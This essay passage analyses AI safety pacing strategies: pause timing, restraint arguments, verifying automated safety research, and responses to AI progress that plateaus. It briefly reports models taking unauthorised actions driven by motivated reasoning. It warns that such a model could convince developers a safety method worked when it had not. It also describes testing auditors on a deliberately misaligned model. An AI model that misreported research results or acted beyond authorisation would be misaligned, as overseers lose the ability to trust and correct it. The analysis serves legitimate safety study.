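If safety research achieved nothing, some ways of slowing down would be harmful. The compute shares would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, and a 21-month lag on research models would raise it by 16.8 points, because dangerous systems would be in use for longer. Pacing proposals therefore depend on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured.

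### Should the learning come early or late?

The case for saving a delay until AI is more powerful rests partly on the idea that stronger models make safety research more productive. Gan tests this by moving a 12-month safety pause along the full-speed path and recalculating the risk:

| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to start | Fall in probability of catastrophe (points) |
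|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 60.2 |
| Tripled | All | 0 | 59.8 |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 |
| Tripled | Half | 9.2 | 47.9 |

Early knowledge protects every later system, so a substantial delay helps only if research becomes more productive and old knowledge also fades. Even then, the best time to start is month 9.2, when capability has completed less than a fifth of its total growth. Starting immediately would still cut the probability by 44.8 percentage points.

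Written reasoning is becoming less useful, which suggests that some safety knowledge does go out of date. But Gan's "half" is only an illustration, and different methods probably go out of date at different rates. A general understanding of why models cheat might stay useful longer than a monitor built for one generation of models.

A pause can also lower the total risk without keeping the monthly danger below the ceiling. In the last case, even an immediate pause would have to last 35.5 months to keep the monthly danger below the ceiling, almost three times as long as the deadline allows.

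### Slowing capability without slowing safety

Using AI equally for all research raises c and k together, so c/k stays the same. Restraining capability while safety research continues raises c/k. For example, halving k doubles the safety research done for each unit of capability, whether growth is exponential or hyperbolic.

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes here for himself, argues for restraint in his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*. He says that at each stage, developers need enough time to make sure the systems they build next won't destroy humanity. Automation helps a great deal because human researchers are scarce and slow, but time still matters even if AI does all the work. Some opponents of restraint accept that, in some realistic scenarios, humanity might survive only by slowing down. Carlsmith writes that their position amounts to "our plan is to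 die" in those scenarios.

The two-rate model makes this argument conditional. If safety research accelerated as much as capability research, and c/k was high enough from the beginning, developers would not need extra time. If either assumption fails, restraint is necessary. Nobody knows c/k or q, so there is a good case for building the ability to slow down before it is clear that anyone will need it. Carlsmith considers this especially important.

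Restraint that also stops safety research loses much of this benefit. Carlsmith criticises proposals to shut down nearly all AI development because they can leave out the alignment research that the shutdown is meant to make time for. In the equations, such a ban lowers c along with k. He also rejects the view that safety researchers should largely abandon technical work to campaign for restraint. Doing so would lower c without necessarily lowering k.

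He is less pessimistic than many about whether rivals would restrain themselves. In his example, the risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. You have a reason to rush if the rival will, but if it won't, rushing adds 40 percentage points of risk and may not be worth it. In that case, counting extinction as zero, holding back is better if you value a shared future more than 56% as much as one your country dominates.

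Game theorists call this a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate as long as it expects the other to. Gan's example of a pause agreement was less favourable because a country that cheated successfully did better than one that cooperated. Carlsmith's version fails if one government doesn't believe in the danger. He also worries that international restraint could concentrate power or favour authoritarian states, and accepts that these drawbacks might sometimes outweigh the benefits even while serious risk remains.

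### Who checks the automated researchers?

Companies need some assurance that an AI system is safe before they rely on it to make other systems safe. Chen and colleagues cite an argument by Bowkis and colleagues that automated research is dangerous when people have to judge the results, because they can fail to catch the AI's mistakes. This can happen even if the AI isn't hostile. In August, Anthropic identified motivated reasoning as one of two alignment problems behind its models' unauthorised actions. Such reasoning could lead a model to conclude, and then convince its developers, that a safety method had worked when it hadn't.

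Human checking reduces this danger but makes calendar time matter again. Suppose AI produces safety results a hundred times as fast as people used to, but people can check them at only three times that original human pace. On the hyperbola with 24 months left, people can check at most what would have taken 72 months to produce at the original pace, however much the AI produces. Any further results would have to be used unchecked.

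Other AI systems could check the research, which may be easier than doing it. A weaker model that developers already understand might catch many errors in a stronger model's work. But if both models learned the same flaw in training, their agreement would be weak evidence that the work is correct.

Developers can test the checkers by hiding known flaws for them to find. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did something similar with a deliberately misaligned model, and AI investigators were better at identifying the problem when they could read translations of the model's internal activity. If companies repeated such tests with each generation of models, they could see whether checking was keeping up with capability. The results would be most useful if the planted flaws resembled those that arise in ordinary training, but those are hard to imitate because nobody has a complete list of them.

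## Which strategies suit AI progress that slows or levels off?

People who check research done by AI at a fixed pace fall behind if capability accelerates. If growth slows enough, they catch up, and so do courts, regulators and other slow institutions. How much they then have to protect against depends on whether growth eventually stops or only slows, and if it stops, at what level of capability.

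### A ceiling above or below the danger

Sub-exponential growth eventually reaches every level of capability, while bounded growth may stop before it reaches a dangerous one. Suppose AI becomes dangerous at level 8. The curves below all start at level 1 and reach level 2 after twelve months.

| Curve | Level at month 24 | Reaches 8 in month |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic with ceiling 6 | 3.3 | never |
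| Quadratic, no ceiling | 3.3 | 53 |
| Logistic with ceiling 9 | 3.6 | 60 |
| Logistic with ceiling 16 | 3.8 | 43 |
| Logistic with ceiling 1,000 | 4.0 | 36 |

The first two curves are almost the same for two years, but only one ever reaches a dangerous level of capability. A slowdown is therefore only weak evidence that growth will stop before that level.

The height of the ceiling matters more than how quickly AI approaches it. AI on the first curve would never reach 8 even if it moved ten times as fast, while halving the speed on the third curve would only delay the danger from month 60 to month 120. But nobody knows how high the ceiling is. New models soon passed the ceiling of the S-curve fitted to METR's data, and Davidson and Houlden guess that the limit of software is many factors of ten above the first automated researcher.

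There may also be several dangerous levels of capability. AI could level off after it can help amateurs attack a hospital's computers but before it can take over a country.

### Institutions that act after harm

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) describes adaptation as a cycle in which society identifies risks, chooses responses, carries them out and measures whether they worked. An 18-month cycle would be too slow for the first two doublings on the quadratic, which take 12 and 17 months, but fast enough for every later one.

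Lawsuits are slower still. Suppose a liability case takes five years. On the twelve-month exponential, AI is 32 times as capable by the verdict, so the ruling may have little to do with the systems then in use. On the logistic with ceiling 16, AI becomes only 1.3 times as capable in the five years after month 60, so the ruling would still be relevant.

The best-known case for relying on ordinary institutions is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They point to self-driving cars, where Waymo was cautious and now leads the industry, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. Regulators could usually tell whose car had caused a crash. Social media harms are much harder to trace to a product, and regulation has been slow. Narayanan and Kapoor expect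 some uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble social media.

Liability also works only if the company and its victims survive the harm. The essay concedes that a careless company's eventual bankruptcy would matter little if the company also destroyed civilisation.

### Capability and diffusion are different curves

*AI as Normal Technology* accepts that AI capabilities will probably increase indefinitely rather than level off. It argues that the effects will be slow because people have to invent new methods, turn them into products, decide to use the products, and then reorganise work and law around them. Factories took decades to benefit much from electricity because owners first had to redesign them around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

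Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, add that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should make anyone more or less sympathetic to their view. *Lossy self-improvement*, by contrast, argues that AI's contribution to its own development is real but won't lead to a fast takeoff.

The use of AI can spread slowly even while the capabilities of the best AI grow at an accelerating rate. A strategy that assumes slow change suits dangers that grow only as fast as AI use spreads, as job loss probably does.

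The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the pace of AI adoption depends on the most aggressive users, not the most cautious. Hospitals may take years to approve an official AI tool, but in one survey 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions. AI companies have even fewer reasons to wait before using their own models, so slow adoption elsewhere would do little to slow the feedback loop in AI research.

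Kapoor and Narayanan accept a similar point about misuse in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, their reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Criminals don't have to retrain a workforce or satisfy a regulator before they use a new model. The argument about misuse therefore depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society prepares.

### How the argument has held up

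Capability has not levelled off since the essay appeared. METR's time horizons have kept rising, and METR found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. This is consistent with a claim about diffusion, which the economic evidence has so far supported. Thompson, who thinks AI's risks are abnormal, agreed in May 2026 that the economy looked normal, with average growth and unemployment below 5%.

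Narayanan and Kapoor have become more open to the possibility that AI will automate its own development. In September 2025, they thought the field was nowhere close to this. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, said their framework was correct "unless and until" there was a discontinuity, for example from self-improvement. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organisation that will measure progress towards self-improvement, among other things. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available.

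Their own evidence suggests that agents still can't do an important part of research. For *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents the main questions from two unpublished papers, thousands of dollars' worth of computing and six days. The papers' authors rejected both attempts. The agents gave up their most ambitious goals within a day, and when the AI reviewers they consulted found problems, the agents mostly added caveats. Two papers are a small sample, and the authors knew that AI had written the attempts. But METR's staff reached a similar verdict when they asked models to design new tests.

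The Hugging Face breach is harder to fit into the framework, which holds that risks arise when people deploy AI rather than when they develop it. The breach happened during an internal test, where the caution that slows adoption in hospitals could not help. But Hugging Face's own AI helped it detect the intrusion, which is the kind of defence Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

### Raising the dangerous level

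They call the general strategy resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. It places defences close to the likely target. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish marketing from fraud, but a mail filter can look for suspicious patterns, and a browser can block a fake website.

Resilience raises the level at which AI becomes dangerous, and how much this helps depends heavily on the curve. Raising that level from 8 to 16 gains six weeks on the hyperbola, 12 months on the exponential and 34 months on the quadratic. On the logistic with ceiling 16, the protection is permanent, because AI capability approaches 16 but never reaches it.

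Cybersecurity shows why a plateau helps defenders. Schneier (2026) notes in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* that Mozilla used Mythos to find 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox and fixed them. If AI stopped improving at that level, attackers with the same model would find much less to exploit in the repaired code. They could still attack new code and anyone who had not installed the update. If AI keeps improving, each new generation may find flaws that the last one missed.

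In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues estimate that AI's hacking abilities double about every five months. They propose a three-year national effort to find and patch flaws in open-source software. At that rate, attackers' tools would become about 150 times as capable by the end of the programme. The early patches would still be useful, but the work would never be finished. Their proposal to use AI to translate critical software into Rust depends less on how AI capabilities grow, because Rust is a programming language that prevents whole classes of error, including errors nobody has found yet.

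Biological defences need more time because, as Chan and colleagues pointed out, people have to manufacture them. Fist and colleagues add that attackers mostly lack information and practical know-how, which AI can supply. They recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA, spending $80 million a year on early detection, stockpiling respirators and testing ways to clean indoor air. Cleaning indoor air, like making code safer, doesn't require predicting the particular attack.

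Slow growth gives society more time to build resilience but doesn't ensure that anyone starts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls current efforts "uneven and largely untested". Kapoor and Narayanan find the US government's record underwhelming. They suspect that restrictions on AI companies tempt the government more because the president can impose them alone, while resilience takes legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies.

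### A lead shrinks near the ceiling

Fist and colleagues estimate that Chinese and freely downloadable models are about eight months behind the best American ones. On the exponential curve that doubles every twelve months, an eight-month lead always makes the leader 1.59 times as capable as the follower. On the logistic curve with ceiling 16, that ratio falls from 1.58 at month 12 to 1.33 at month 43 and 1.04 at month 84. Fist and colleagues think that tighter export controls and better protection against copying could extend the lead to more than two years. At month 84 on the logistic curve, even a two-year lead would make the leader only 1.24 times as capable.

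A country that plans to use its lead to slow AI development has to do so before growth levels off. The same is true of a company like Anthropic, whose promise to delay depends partly on having a clear lead. A country with more chips would keep some advantage after growth levels off, because it could run more copies of equally good models.

Losing a lead makes unexpected discoveries more dangerous. After US agencies and eight technology companies urged a rapid move to encryption that can resist quantum computers, Mowshowitz (2026) warned in *AI #197* that AI will gain abilities nobody had considered. He thought some of them might have terrifying consequences if American companies did not have a large lead with models they keep to themselves.

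Dangerous abilities also get cheaper as developers use computing power more efficiently. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) separates two effects of this efficiency. The access effect lets more people reach a given level of performance, and the performance effect gives everyone more performance for the same money. While capabilities are growing, the leader has a stronger model to use for defence by the time others acquire a dangerous ability. At a ceiling, only the access effect remains. If a dangerous model costs $1 billion to train and the cost falls threefold a year, it costs about $4 million after five years. Even if efficiency also stopped improving, someone could still steal or publish the model.

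### Triggers that never come

Some plans depend on AI progress accelerating or reaching a set level. For example, one of the two triggers in Anthropic's threshold for automated research requires accelerating progress. Under Fist and colleagues' version of pacing, companies would move resources from the riskiest research to defence and safety once AI crossed a set threshold. If AI levelled off just below that threshold, the shift would never begin, although the danger might be nearly as great as at the threshold.

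Gradual harms may never set off a trigger either. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that if AI is a normal technology, inequality, mass surveillance and the concentration of power will matter more than catastrophes, and these can build up without a single alarming event. A rule could avoid this problem by taking effect on a fixed date, or when the price of a dangerous ability falls below a set amount.

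### Danger without growth

In Gan's terms, a plateau removes the step hazard but leaves the state hazard, the danger of having the current system in use. Suppose the state hazard is a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each month. Over 20 years, the total is

1 − 0.999^240 = 21%

If the ability spreads steadily from one holder to ten during those years, and each adds 0.1% a month, the total is about 73%.

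Improving protections can keep the total down, but only if the hazard falls fast enough:

| Monthly hazard, starting at 0.1% | Within 20 years | Within 100 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | 21% | 70% | certain |
| Falls to ½ after 5 years, ⅓ after 10, ¼ after 15, and so on | 9% | 17% | certain |
| Halves every 5 years | 8% | 8% | 8% |

The last two rows are hard to tell apart for 20 years, and protections keep improving in both. But in the second row each improvement is proportionally smaller than the one before, so the risks still add up without limit.

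The plateau might also end. AI progress could stall because researchers lack one idea, while companies keep buying chips. If computing power doubled every year during a five-year stall, whoever found the missing idea could apply it with 32 times as much computing power as when the stall began.
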